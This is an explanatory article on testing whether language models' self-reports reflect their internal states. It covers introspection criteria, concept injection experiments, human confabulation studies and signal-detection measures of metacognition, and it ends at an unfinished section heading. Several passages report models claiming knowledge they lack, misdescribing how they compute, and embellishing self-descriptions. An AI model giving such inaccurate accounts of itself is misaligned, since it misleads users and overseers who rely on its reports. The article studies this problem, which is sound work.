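# Measuring whether language models' self-reports track their internal states

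## What it means for a self-report to track an internal state

A self-report is a statement or rating that a system gives about its own knowledge, confidence or processing. A language model may write, for example, that it knows an answer, that it is unsure, or that it noticed something odd in its own processing. Such a report tracks an internal state if the state helps cause it, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model may instead have learned to write sentences of this sort and would have written the same one regardless of its state.

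### From text to activations to text

A language model takes in text and continues it. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. These numbers are the model's activations, and an internal state is a pattern in them, not in the text the model reads or writes. From the last layer's activations, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The model produces a self-report such as "I'm not certain about that date" in the same way as any other sentence.

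Developers first train a model to predict text, most of it written by people and full of feelings, doubts and remembered trains of thought. In post-training, they then tune the model on example dialogues and people's ratings of its answers, which gives it its assistant manner, including a settled way of talking about itself. Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* describes the resulting difficulty, which philosophers call the gaming problem, in which a system trained on human talk can give every verbal sign of an inner state using only learned statistical patterns.

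How to check a self-report depends on what it is about. If a model claims to know who wrote *Middlemarch*, an experimenter can ask it. Checking a report of uncertainty ("I'm 70 percent sure") takes many questions, because the test is whether about 70 percent of the answers with that rating are right. Checking a report about internal processing ("an odd thought just came up") requires reading the model's activations, or changing them and observing the effect on the report, because there is no external fact to compare it with.

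Models' reports about what they know can also be indirect. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an earlier case study of how a model distinguishes people and things it knows about from those it does not. The mechanism for making this distinction appeared to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about them. A model built this way could usually be right about what it knows without retrieving that knowledge.

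### Grounding and three further criteria

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, calls a report grounded if it depends causally on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. Lindsey's counterexample is a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model", the transformer being the neural network design behind the major chatbots. The description is true, but the model produces it because it learned the sentence in training, not because it inspected its architecture. If a model with a different architecture had learned the same sentence, it would still produce it, and the sentence would be false. Such a report is a trained artifact, meaning that it comes from a learned way of talking and does not depend on the state at the time.

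Lindsey counts a report as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria, including grounding and accuracy. Models often fail the accuracy criterion. They claim to know things they don't, deny knowing things they do, and misdescribe how they do calculations.

The third criterion, internality, requires that the state influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written. Suppose an experimenter alters a model's activations so that it keeps returning to one subject. After a few sentences the model may remark that it keeps doing this, but by then it could have inferred this from its own text, as any reader could.

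The last criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to define. Lindsey requires that the report derive from an internal representation of the state, and not from a direct translation of the state into language. In Lindsey's hypothetical example, an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating the neurons that push it towards the word "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and the stimulation makes "love" the next word. The report is accurate and grounded, and its cause is internal, but nothing in the model represented the state, as something like "a thought about love", before the word came out.

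Lindsey concedes that the experiments do not demonstrate such representations directly. They use concept injection, which adds the activation pattern of a known concept to a model's activations while it runs, and the experimenter then asks whether the model notices any unexpected thought. Injecting "love" does not by itself make "yes" a more likely answer, so a model that answers yes with the injection and no without it must have done some further processing. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses the same four criteria and goes further on this one. It reports that information about the state is processed, and its expression is regulated, before the model generates an answer. The study calls this a functional metacognitive interpretation, which is a fair label for evidence that is still indirect.

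### A looser definition

Comșa and Shanahan (2025) had already proposed a simpler definition in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. This definition includes accuracy and grounding but not the other two criteria.

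Comșa and Shanahan apply the definition to two cases. In one, Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants and then described its creative process in six steps. The last step included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no way to do. They allow that a charitable reader could match some of the other steps to real events in the network, but they think imitation of human writers explains the description far better, so they conclude that it doesn't meet the definition.

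The other case concerns temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. The model receives no direct information about it. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth", called the sentence plain and factual, and answered LOW. At a high setting it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains, remarked on its own whimsy, and answered HIGH. The answers were not always right, and Comșa and Shanahan did not measure how often they were. They accept the case because the temperature clearly influenced the answer, by shaping the sentence that the model reasoned from.

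Lindsey's internality criterion excludes this chain. The case is especially clear for temperature, which directly affects only how each token is sampled. The activations leading up to the first written token are the same at either setting, so the model could find a clue only in the text it has written. A person who read the elephant sentence could make the same guess. Zakharova, a philosopher, argues that this kind of information would support a judgment about another system equally well, whereas genuine introspection, on her view, leaves no room for mistaking someone else's state for one's own. Comșa and Shanahan have an answer, since one family of theories holds that people also learn about their own minds by applying to themselves the methods they use on others.

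The best definition to use depends on the purpose of the report. A user who only wants to know the temperature has no reason to care how the model arrived at its answer. But internality is necessary for anyone who hopes to learn things from self-reports that the transcript doesn't show, and most of the experiments on internal processing are designed to ensure it.

### Why "trained" does not mean "ungrounded"

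The fact that training produced a language model's self-reports is not enough reason to dismiss them all, because people also learn how to report their internal states. A child learns the word "dizzy" from adults who cannot feel the child's dizziness and go by visible signs such as staggering. Years later, the person still knows the word because of that training, but says it on a given afternoon because they are dizzy. Grounding concerns what a report depends on when the speaker gives it, rather than how the speaker learned the word.

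Training can produce either kind of dependence. If developers taught a model to write "I'm fairly confident" after every answer, the phrase would be an artifact. If they rewarded the phrase only when the answer was right, training would favor tying it to whatever in the model's activations predicts a correct answer. Something close to the second approach has worked. As Lindsey notes, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state calibrated uncertainty in words, and the calibration held up moderately well on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Although calibration alone doesn't establish whether the model used its internal state or had learned which questions tend to be hard, the reports were clearly informative despite being trained.

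A single answer can also mix grounded and ungrounded claims. When Claude Opus 4.1 correctly identified an injected pattern for text in capital letters, it also described the pattern as "overly intense". Lindsey treats the detection and identification as grounded, and the description as possible embellishment. Verifying one claim in an answer therefore doesn't show that the others are grounded.

### People confabulate too

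People can explain their own choices fluently and sincerely and still be wrong about what caused them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a mock consumer survey in which 52 passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewer raised it. *Stranger than Fiction*, an article on the costs and benefits of everyday confabulation, treats the study as a classic example. It defines confabulation as answering a question without access to the answer, when "I don't know" would have been correct, and without intending to deceive.

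Nisbett and Wilson think the reasons people give for their responses come from theories, many of them learned from their culture, about what causes such responses. Their best evidence is an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters varied five details, such as her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. They rated the applicant on four qualities and then reported how much each detail had influenced each rating. Other participants, who never saw a file, guessed how such details would influence them. Correlations between the reports and the guesses ranged from 0.77 to 0.99.

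For ratings of intelligence, the women's reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects of the details, but the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the women's reports had almost no accuracy, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is not enough to show awareness, and that a report should have to be more accurate than the guess of an observer who has only a general description of the situation. Like the transformer sentence, the women's reports about intelligence were accurate, but anyone who had learned the theory could have given them. Information that lets a report beat the observer is called privileged access.

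Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that their study does not show that people always lack self-knowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and the stocking buyers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking case tests knowledge of what caused a decision, which is different from introspection of the deciding itself. Later experiments have also found more accurate self-reports. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Adam Morris and colleagues had people choose between options with several attributes and then report how much weight they had given to each. The average correlation between the reported weights and the weights that best fitted their choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86, depending on the study. Human self-reports seem to be grounded for some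 processes and confabulated for others, and how convincing a report sounds is a poor guide to whether it is grounded.

### An early plan for testing models

Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, wanted to use language models' self-reports to investigate whether AI systems might have experiences or desires that matter morally. They considered the self-reports of the time spurious as evidence, since imitation of human writing and the preferences of human raters could account for them. They proposed that developers train a model on many questions about itself that have known answers, such as whether it can perform a certain task, whether it wrote a given passage, and which part of the input most influenced its answer.

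Perez and Long's plan tries to prevent a model from answering questions about itself correctly without introspecting. Developers would remove documents that describe the model from its training data. They would also keep the model from inferring facts about itself by generating many answers and reading them, an earlier form of Lindsey's internality requirement. To test generalization, they would hold out whole categories of questions from training. They would train a control model on matched questions that are not about itself, such as questions about average accuracy on school mathematics instead of its own accuracy. The difference between the two models' answers would estimate what introspection adds. Perez and Long would then check whether reports stay consistent across rewordings and between similar models, and look for plausible causes of the reports in the activations.

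They say they are not confident it will work. Comșa and Shanahan worry that such training could yield a "mysterious" faculty whose causal links nobody can trace. The weakest step is the last one, from questions with an answer key to questions about pain or desire, which have none. The plan doesn't need that step for knowledge, confidence and many facts about processing, because an answer key exists or an experimenter can create one.

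### Separating sensitivity from willingness to say yes

Testing whether a model's self-reports track an internal state requires signal trials, on which the state is present, and noise trials, on which it is absent. If an experimenter induces the state on all of a hundred trials and the model reports it every time, the perfect score is uninformative, because a model that always answered yes would earn it too. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the same warning about memory tests that show people only faces they have already seen, and calls the mistake surprisingly common. A yes on a signal trial is a hit, and a yes on a noise trial is a false alarm. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F describe performance completely, since the miss rate is 1 − H and the correct-rejection rate is 1 − F.

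Signal detection theory explains these two rates by two separate properties of the observer, sensitivity and criterion. Each trial gives the observer a randomly varying amount of evidence. The evidence forms one bell curve across noise trials and another, higher on the scale, across signal trials. Sensitivity is the distance between the curves. The criterion is the threshold that the evidence must pass for the observer to answer yes. It is a matter of policy, so instructions or incentives can move it without moving the curves.

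To recover both from the data, one converts each rate into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion of cases falls. A rate of 0.50 gives 0, a rate of 0.84 gives about 1, and a rate of 0.16 gives about −1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and it is 0 for an observer who cannot tell the conditions apart. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the observer is conservative and needs a lot of evidence before saying yes, while a negative c means the observer is liberal. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which swaps the meanings of positive and negative values.

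Wixted's example has two people trying to recognize faces from a list they studied earlier:

| Observer | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 1.99 | 0 | 84 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.05 | 0 | 2.05 | −1.03 | 74 |

In signal detection terms, A and B have equally good memories, but B says yes more readily. This difference gives B more hits and A a higher percent correct. An observer with the opposite habit to B's, whose hit rate is 0.50 and false-alarm rate is 0.02, also has a d′ of 2.05, but a c of +1.03. This cautious observer misses half the studied faces despite having a memory as good as B's.

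The same arithmetic applies when the signal is a state inside a language model. A model trained into giving the same answer on every trial has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so it has no sensitivity, even if the answer is sometimes true. A low hit rate doesn't prove that a model can't detect the state, because the model may have a high criterion for reporting it. A high d′ doesn't show how the model detects the state. Gemini could in principle distinguish high from low temperature well just by reading its own sentences, so the experiment must be designed to show that the reports depend on internal access.

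These formulas have two practical limits for cautious observers. First, they assume that both curves are normal and equally wide, which a single pair of rates cannot test. If the assumption is false, d′ shifts with the criterion. Second, a false-alarm rate of exactly 0 has no finite z-score. One standard correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. An observer with 20 hits in 100 signal trials and no false alarms in 100 noise trials then gets a d′ of about 1.75 and a c of about 1.70. With 200 hits in 1,000 signal trials and no false alarms in 1,000 noise trials, d′ rises to about 2.45, although the raw rates are the same. When false alarms are this rare, d′ depends heavily on the number of noise trials.

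A forced-choice task avoids the criterion. The observer must pick which of several alternatives contains the signal, knowing that exactly one does, and cannot answer "nothing there". If the observer has no prior preference among the alternatives, the proportion of correct answers measures sensitivity directly. Chance performance is one half with two alternatives and one third with three.

When an observer decides whether they have seen a face before, they make a type 1 judgment, a judgment about the world. If they add that they are fairly sure, they make a type 2 judgment, which is about the type 1 judgment and can be good or bad independently of it. Two observers with the same d′, meaning they are equally good at telling old faces from new ones, might differ widely in how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

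## How psychologists separate metacognitive sensitivity from bias

Two people can be equally good at knowing when they are right, even if one says "I'm sure" after almost every answer and the other says it only occasionally. Metacognitive bias is a person's overall tendency to report high or low confidence, regardless of accuracy. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well their confidence distinguishes their correct answers from their errors. Psychologists have repeatedly found that measures meant to capture sensitivity also varied with bias or task difficulty.

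Separating sensitivity from bias takes many ratings from the same person. Suppose someone rates their memory at 8 out of 10 and then does badly on a memory test. Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition* that this person may be unable to tell how good their memory is, or may just be reluctant to give themselves a low mark. One rating isn't enough to tell which. The same problem affects Kruger and Dunning's finding that the worst performers on a test misjudge their own performance the most. Low skill may impair self-assessment, as Kruger and Dunning thought, but people who find a task hard also have noisier evidence about how they are doing.

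### Confidence against accuracy

The simplest usable data come from a person who answers many questions and marks each answer as high or low confidence. Every trial then falls into one of four cells:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Type 2 hit | Type 2 miss |
| Wrong answer | Type 2 false alarm | Type 2 correct rejection |

The type 2 hit rate, H₂, is the proportion of correct answers that the person marks as high confidence. The type 2 false-alarm rate, F₂, is the proportion of incorrect answers that the person marks as high confidence. If the two rates are equal, confidence carries no information about accuracy.

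The table compares ratings with the facts of the task, which can differ from the person's experience. Fleming and Lau give the example of someone who vividly hallucinates a target and confidently reports it. The experimenter has to count this as a type 2 false alarm, even though the confidence fits what the person saw. Low metacognitive sensitivity therefore doesn't prove that someone had no experience to report.

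An obvious way to summarize the table is to correlate its rows with its columns. Code correct answers and high confidence as 1 and everything else as 0, and the ordinary correlation between the two is called phi. Take two raters who each get 150 answers right and 50 wrong:

| Rater | Correct, high | Correct, low | Wrong, high | Wrong, low | H₂ | F₂ | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 126 | 24 | 25 | 25 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
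| B | 75 | 75 | 8 | 42 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Rater A reports high confidence more often than rater B. If we convert H₂ and F₂ to z-scores, as is done for ordinary hit and false-alarm rates, the difference between them is 0.99 for both raters. By that standard the raters are equally sensitive and differ only in bias, yet phi is higher for A. In the extreme case, someone who never reported high confidence would have no measurable correlation between confidence and accuracy, however well they could tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

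Memory researchers have mostly used a different correlation, gamma. It is calculated from every pair of one correct answer and one error, excluding pairs with equal confidence. Gamma is the proportion of the remaining pairs in which the correct answer had higher confidence, minus the proportion in which the error did. For Rater A, the correct answer had higher confidence in 126 × 25 = 3,150 pairs and the error did in 24 × 25 = 600, so gamma is 2,550 / 3,750, or 0.68. Rater B's gamma is also 0.68, but the match is a coincidence of this example. In simulations that Fleming and Lau cite, Masson and Rotello found that gamma also shifts with the tendency to give high or low ratings, so two groups could differ in gamma only because one tends to give higher ratings.

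### Why type 2 d′ fails

Ordinary d′ removes the effect of an observer's willingness to say yes. Several groups used the analogous type 2 d′, z(H₂) − z(F₂), to try to remove the effect of an observer's willingness to say "I'm sure".

The calculation wrongly assumes that the evidence behind correct answers and the evidence behind errors follow two bell curves of equal width. In signal detection theory, the evidence follows one bell curve for each of the two stimuli, and the observer's criterion divides both. For either answer, the correct trials are the large part of one curve on that answer's side of the criterion, and the errors are the tail of the other curve on the same side. Neither part is a bell curve, and their widths differ. Galvin and colleagues worked this out mathematically in 2003.

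The size of the resulting error is easy to calculate. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, derive the type 2 rates directly from the ordinary model. In the simplest case, the two stimuli produce evidence centered at −d′/2 and d′/2, and the observer answers according to which side of zero the evidence falls on. The observer reports high confidence if the evidence is more than a distance k from zero. Write N(x) for the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x, which makes N the reverse of the z conversion. Then:

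H₂ = N(d′/2 − k) / N(d′/2)

F₂ = N(−d′/2 − k) / N(−d′/2)

The denominators are the proportions of trials that the observer gets right and wrong, and the numerators are the proportions that are right or wrong and also beyond k. Maniscalco and Lau's example has d′ = 2 and k = 1, which gives H₂ = 0.59 and F₂ = 0.14. The next table keeps the observer the same and varies only k, the amount of evidence needed for high confidence:

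| k | H₂ | F₂ | Phi | Gamma | Type 2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 1.50 |

As the observer becomes more cautious, phi falls by almost half while gamma and type 2 d′ rise, even though the observer's access to the evidence stays the same. So raters A and B may not have been equally sensitive, even though their z-differences are equal.

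### The type 2 ROC curve

Plotting H₂ against F₂ for every possible value of k gives the observer's type 2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which passes through the three pairs in the table. A change in bias moves the observer along the curve, and a change in sensitivity moves the whole curve.

A graded rating scale contains several thresholds, so experimenters don't have to persuade people to adopt one after another. With a four-point scale, the experimenter first counts ratings of 2 and above as high confidence, then 3 and above, then only 4. Suppose someone gives a 4 to 30 percent of their correct answers and 10 percent of their errors, at least a 3 to 60 and 40 percent, and at least a 2 to 80 and 60 percent. Joining these three points to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.65.

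This area, called AUROC2, equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from errors, and 1 means that every correct answer is rated above every error. AUROC2 requires no assumptions about the shapes of the distributions. In theory bias doesn't affect it, but in practice a coarse confidence scale can make AUROC2 depend on bias. If the observer in the table above used only two confidence levels, the straight-line area would be 0.70, 0.73 or 0.59 depending on k, whereas the area under the full curve is 0.80.

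Another problem with AUROC2 is that it rises as the task gets easier, whatever rating scale is used. For an observer who uses the evidence perfectly, the formulas give an area of 0.66 when d′ is 1, 0.80 when d′ is 2 and 0.90 when d′ is 3, even though the observer is equally good at self-assessment in all three cases. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, attributes this to guessing. People guess more often on a hard task, and even a perfect judge of their own evidence can't know which guesses are right, so more guessing lowers AUROC2. Differences in AUROC2 between two groups or tasks are therefore hard to interpret unless accuracy is about the same in both.

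### Meta-d′ and M-ratio

One solution is to set the task's difficulty so that everyone performs equally well. The other is to calculate how good the ratings could have been at the observed level of performance. Maniscalco and Lau (2012) proposed meta-d′, the measure that most researchers now use for this, in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*.

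An observer with a d′ of 0 is right only by luck, so if its confidence ratings draw on the same evidence as its answers, they can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. With a higher d′, the ratings can distinguish them better. The formulas above show that d′ and the criterion fully determine the type 2 ROC curve of an ideal observer, one whose confidence uses all the evidence that its decision used. For a given criterion, each value of d′ has its own curve, and these curves don't cross.

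Because the curves don't cross, psychologists can also run the calculation backwards. They find the ideal curve on which a person's actual ratings fall and read off its d′. This is meta-d′, the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce those ratings. They calculate the person's ordinary d′ from their answers.

Someone with a d′ of 2 and no preference between the two answers gets 84 percent of trials right. Suppose they report high confidence on 45 percent of their correct answers and 22 percent of their errors. An ideal observer with the same d′ who was highly confident on 45 percent of correct answers would be highly confident on only about 6 percent of errors. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would match the person's rates of 45 and 22 percent, so the person's meta-d′ is 1, half their actual d′.

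Meta-d′ and d′ have the same units, so one can divide the first by the second to get M-ratio, or metacognitive efficiency, which is 0.5 in this example and 1 for an ideal observer. Noise that affects only confidence can lower it below 1. In *HMeta-d*, Fleming (2017) simulated an observer with a d′ of 2, then added random noise to the evidence behind the confidence rating but not the decision. Accuracy stayed the same, while M-ratio fell to about 0.64.

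However, researchers can't identify the cause of a low M-ratio from the ratio alone. Fleming and Lau note that the same drop appears when the rating is based on noisier evidence and when the person's standard for "high confidence" varies from trial to trial. The second cause is closer to inconsistent use of the scale than to poor access to the evidence.

In practice, researchers fit meta-d′ to every level of the confidence scale. With four confidence levels there are three thresholds on each side of the criterion, and software searches for the meta-d′ and six thresholds that make the observed counts most probable. The thresholds on the two sides can vary freely. Suppose that the observer with a d′ of 2 requires evidence of 1.5 for high confidence in one answer but only 0.76 for the other. Maniscalco and Lau calculate that this lowers the overall H₂ from 0.59 to 0.54 while F₂ stays at 0.14.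 In a meta-d′ analysis, this change counts as bias, so the observer is still considered ideal. It could also be described as worse self-assessment, because the observer applies different standards to equally good evidence. Maniscalco and Lau leave open which description is better.

Researchers can also fit meta-d′ separately for each answer, which is useful if people may judge their "yes" answers better than their "no" answers. But confidence ratings alone may not be enough to distinguish a person who monitors one kind of answer better than the other from a person whose evidence is more variable when a signal is present, because the two can produce nearly the same data.

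### Borrowing strength from the group

Estimates of meta-d′ from one person are noisy, but researchers usually estimate an M-ratio for each participant and then compare groups as if all the estimates were equally reliable. Some participants also never report high confidence after an error, which leaves an empty cell in their data. With few trials, the usual correction for empty cells can distort the result.

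Fleming's alternative is a hierarchical Bayesian fit. The model assumes that the logarithm of M-ratio follows a bell curve across the group. It estimates that curve and each person's M-ratio together, so the group has more influence on a person's estimate when that person has less data. Empty cells need no correction. The fit gives a range of plausible values for the group's M-ratio, and this range is wider when there is less data.

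Fleming tested the method on simulated groups of 20 people whose true M-ratio was known. With fewer than about 200 trials per person, the standard methods produced too many false positives, in which a group's M-ratio appeared to differ from its true value. The hierarchical fit kept these false positives under control down to about 50 trials per person. In real data, it confirmed that seven patients with damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex had lower metacognitive efficiency on a visual task than 19 healthy people.

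Meta-d′ applies only to tasks in which each trial has one of two stimuli and one of two responses. For other tasks, Fleming suggests AUROC2, which again requires matching accuracy.

### Calibration and resolution

Ratings such as "high" or "4" have no meaning outside the experiment, so there is no correct rating to compare them with. If people instead give the probability that they are right, their bias has a natural zero point. They are well calibrated if each stated probability matches the proportion of answers given that probability that are correct. People are typically overconfident, with average ratings above their accuracy.

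Weather forecasters and decision researchers score such probabilities with the Brier score. For each answer, it takes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, and then averages over all answers. Lower is better. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = O + C − R

If p is the overall proportion correct, O = p(1 − p), which depends only on how hard the task was. The other two terms require grouping the answers by stated probability. The calibration term, C, is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its proportion correct, weighted by group size. The resolution term, R, is the average squared gap between each group's proportion correct and p. It is large when the ratings sort correct answers and errors into different groups, regardless of the probabilities stated for those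 groups. Calibration thus depends on how a person uses the scale, while resolution is related to metacognitive sensitivity.

Fleming and Lau illustrate the difference between calibration and resolution with a woman who answers 60 percent of a set of general knowledge questions correctly. She rates her confidence at 90 percent for every correct answer and 80 percent for every error. She is far too confident overall, so her calibration is poor, but her ratings perfectly separate her errors from her correct answers. The variance of her outcomes (O) is 0.24, her calibration error (C) is 0.262 and her resolution (R) is 0.24, which gives a Brier score (O + C − R) of 0.262. R can't exceed O in this formula, so her resolution is already as high as it can be. Spreading out her ratings more could improve only her calibration, although Fleming and Lau say it could raise her resolution.

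A second person who also gets 60 percent right, but rates every answer at 60 percent, has perfect calibration and no resolution. Their Brier score is 0.24, which is better than the woman's, although their ratings are useless for finding errors. Anyone who had seen enough of the woman's answers could turn her ratings into a perfect forecast by changing 90 to 100 and 80 to 0, but no relabeling would help with the second person's ratings. A good Brier score or calibration curve is therefore weak evidence that someone can tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

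Like AUROC2 scores, resolution scores from tasks of different difficulty aren't directly comparable, because the upper limit of resolution is O, which shrinks as accuracy approaches 100 percent.

### How the measures perform on real data

Most of these properties come from theory and simulation, and real ratings may behave differently. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on six datasets of two-choice perceptual tasks from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments with confidence ratings. Five of the measures were phi, gamma, AUROC2, meta-d′ and the difference in average confidence between correct answers and errors. Another ten adjusted each of these five for the value expected of an ideal observer, either by dividing by it or by subtracting it. The last two, meta-noise and meta-uncertainty, were parameters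 of detailed models of how confidence judgments go wrong.

To check that the measures responded to metacognition, Rahnev made the confidence ratings less accurate in 2, 4 or 6 percent of the trials, lowering them by one point when the answer was correct and raising them by one point when it was wrong. All 17 measures fell. In one dataset, 70 people had judged whether a display contained more X's or O's, for 3,000 trials each. Their average meta-d′ was 1.14 with the original ratings, and dropped to 0.98, 0.84 and 0.72 when 2, 4 and 6 percent of the trials were altered.

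Such a drop is easier to notice with more trials. Rahnev compared the effect of corrupting 2 percent of the ratings with how much each measure normally varies between batches of trials. Averaged over the 17 measures, the drop was 0.35 standard deviations with batches of 50 trials, 0.50 with 100, 0.70 with 200 and 1.04 with 400. Most measures were about equally precise, but meta-uncertainty was clearly noisier.

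AUROC2 and meta-d′ depended strongly on task performance, rising by an average of 2.29 and 2.47 standard deviations between the hardest and easiest conditions. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ removed most of this dependence but overcorrected slightly, so M-ratio fell by 0.18. Subtracting d′ overcorrected more, and the difference fell by 0.58. Guggenmos had found the same pattern in the Confidence Database, which then held data from 6,912 participants. As d′ rose, M-ratio declined slightly but reliably, and meta-d′ minus d′ declined more.

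Rahnev recoded the ratings to imitate people who rate their confidence more boldly or more timidly. Bolder ratings raised AUROC2 by about half a standard deviation and M-ratio by 0.27. Both results conflict with the idea, common in earlier work, that these measures are free of bias, although M-ratio's error is modest. Rahnev says these effects are currently hard to explain.

The measures' main weakness was poor stability over time. Within a single session, estimates from odd and even trials correlated above 0.83 for every measure once there were at least 100 trials. For the X's and O's dataset, Rahnev could also compare the same people on different days. M-ratio's reliability between days was only 0.16 with 50 trials and 0.42 with 400 (1 is perfect agreement). AUROC2 and the other uncorrected measures were more reliable, possibly only because they partly measure accuracy, which is more stable.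 The between-day results come from one dataset, though an earlier study with 25 participants had also found low values for M-ratio. This low reliability casts doubt on any claim that a particular person has good or bad metacognition based on one session, but much less doubt on comparisons between conditions within a session.

Dividing by d′ also causes problems when d′ is small. Guggenmos found that even among people with at least 400 trials and a d′ above 0.5, 2.4 percent had a negative M-ratio and 4 percent had one above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, 10 percent were above 1.5. Rahnev advises researchers to aim for a d′ above 1 and to collect at least 100 trials per person, or 400 to compare individuals. He also recommends using one level of difficulty, because mixing easy and hard trials inflates the scores. A person can then score higher just by being more confident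 on the easy trials.

Rahnev still recommends M-ratio as the default because no alternative did clearly better across all the tests. But he warns against the usual interpretation, given by Fleming and Lau, that an M-ratio of 0.7 means 30 percent of the evidence available for the decision is lost when the person rates their confidence. Variation in difficulty or a shifting threshold can also move M-ratio away from 1, so its value alone doesn't show that any evidence was lost or gained.

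### Blind insight

Methods based on meta-d′ assume that an observer whose answers are at chance can't know which of them are right. Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014), in *Blind Insight*, looked for people whose confidence tracks their accuracy even though their accuracy is no better than guessing. This is the reverse of blindsight, in which patients make accurate visual judgments while denying that they see anything.

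The pooled data came from eight experiments with 450 students. Each student memorized strings of letters and afterwards learned that the strings had followed a complex set of rules. The students then saw 60 or 64 new strings, half of which obeyed the rules. For each string, they judged whether it obeyed them and rated their confidence from 50 (a pure guess) to 100 (certainty). People often do better than chance on this task without being able to state the rules.

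It is hard to identify people who are truly at chance, because some of the students with the lowest scores were merely unlucky and will do better on other trials. Scott and colleagues therefore selected people using the early trials and analyzed only the later ones. Selecting students with a d′ of zero or below on the first half didn't work, because their d′ on the second half was 0.20. Selecting on the first three quarters worked, as these students had an average d′ of −0.06 in the final quarter, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

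Only 33 of the 450 students qualified and had usable data. Their type 2 d′ was 0.23, significantly above zero and about the same as that of 165 students who could do the task. They were right on 50 percent of the judgments they made with some confidence, which is chance level, and on only 42 percent of those they called guesses. Some information about the rules must have influenced their confidence but not their answers, and Scott and colleagues suggest that the students were unconsciously detecting their own errors.

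The group tested several more ordinary explanations. If students had sometimes pressed the wrong key, noticed it and then reported no confidence, their confident answers should have been right about 58 percent of the time. In a simulation of students who didn't know the rules and whose evidence was more variable for one kind of string, type 2 d′ reached 0.23 in only 1 percent of runs. In a second simulation, where an unstable criterion hid real knowledge, d′ was as low as zero in 0.2 percent of runs. Type 2 d′ is a flawed measure of how much metacognition someone has, but that matters less here because the question is only whether the students had any.

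The evidence is still limited. Each of the 33 students contributed only 15 or 16 trials to the analysis, far fewer than any recommendation above, and the main result had a p-value of 0.028. The group's average meta-d′ was 1.10, with a standard error of 0.43, so the estimate is not very reliable. Scott and colleagues say more research is needed to find out whether the effect occurs in other tasks.

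If blind insight is real, it contradicts the assumption that confidence draws only on the evidence behind the decision. Confidence must then use additional information or use the same information differently. Fleming allows for this, listing hunches and continued processing after the decision as reasons meta-d′ might exceed d′. Meta-d′ can still be calculated, because it only describes the ratings in units of d′, whatever their source. But an M-ratio of 1 becomes a point of comparison instead of an upper limit, and the ratio is meaningless for people like these 33 students, whose d′ is close to zero.

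## Language models' confidence ratings under the same measures

A language model can rate 10,000 answers without fatigue affecting the results, and an experimenter can start a new conversation for every question so that earlier trials don't influence later ones. This makes it easy to avoid the shortage of trials that weakens many human studies. Applying meta-d′ is harder because it requires tasks with two stimuli and two responses, whereas most tests of language models use open-ended or multiple-choice questions.

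### Three models on two-choice tasks

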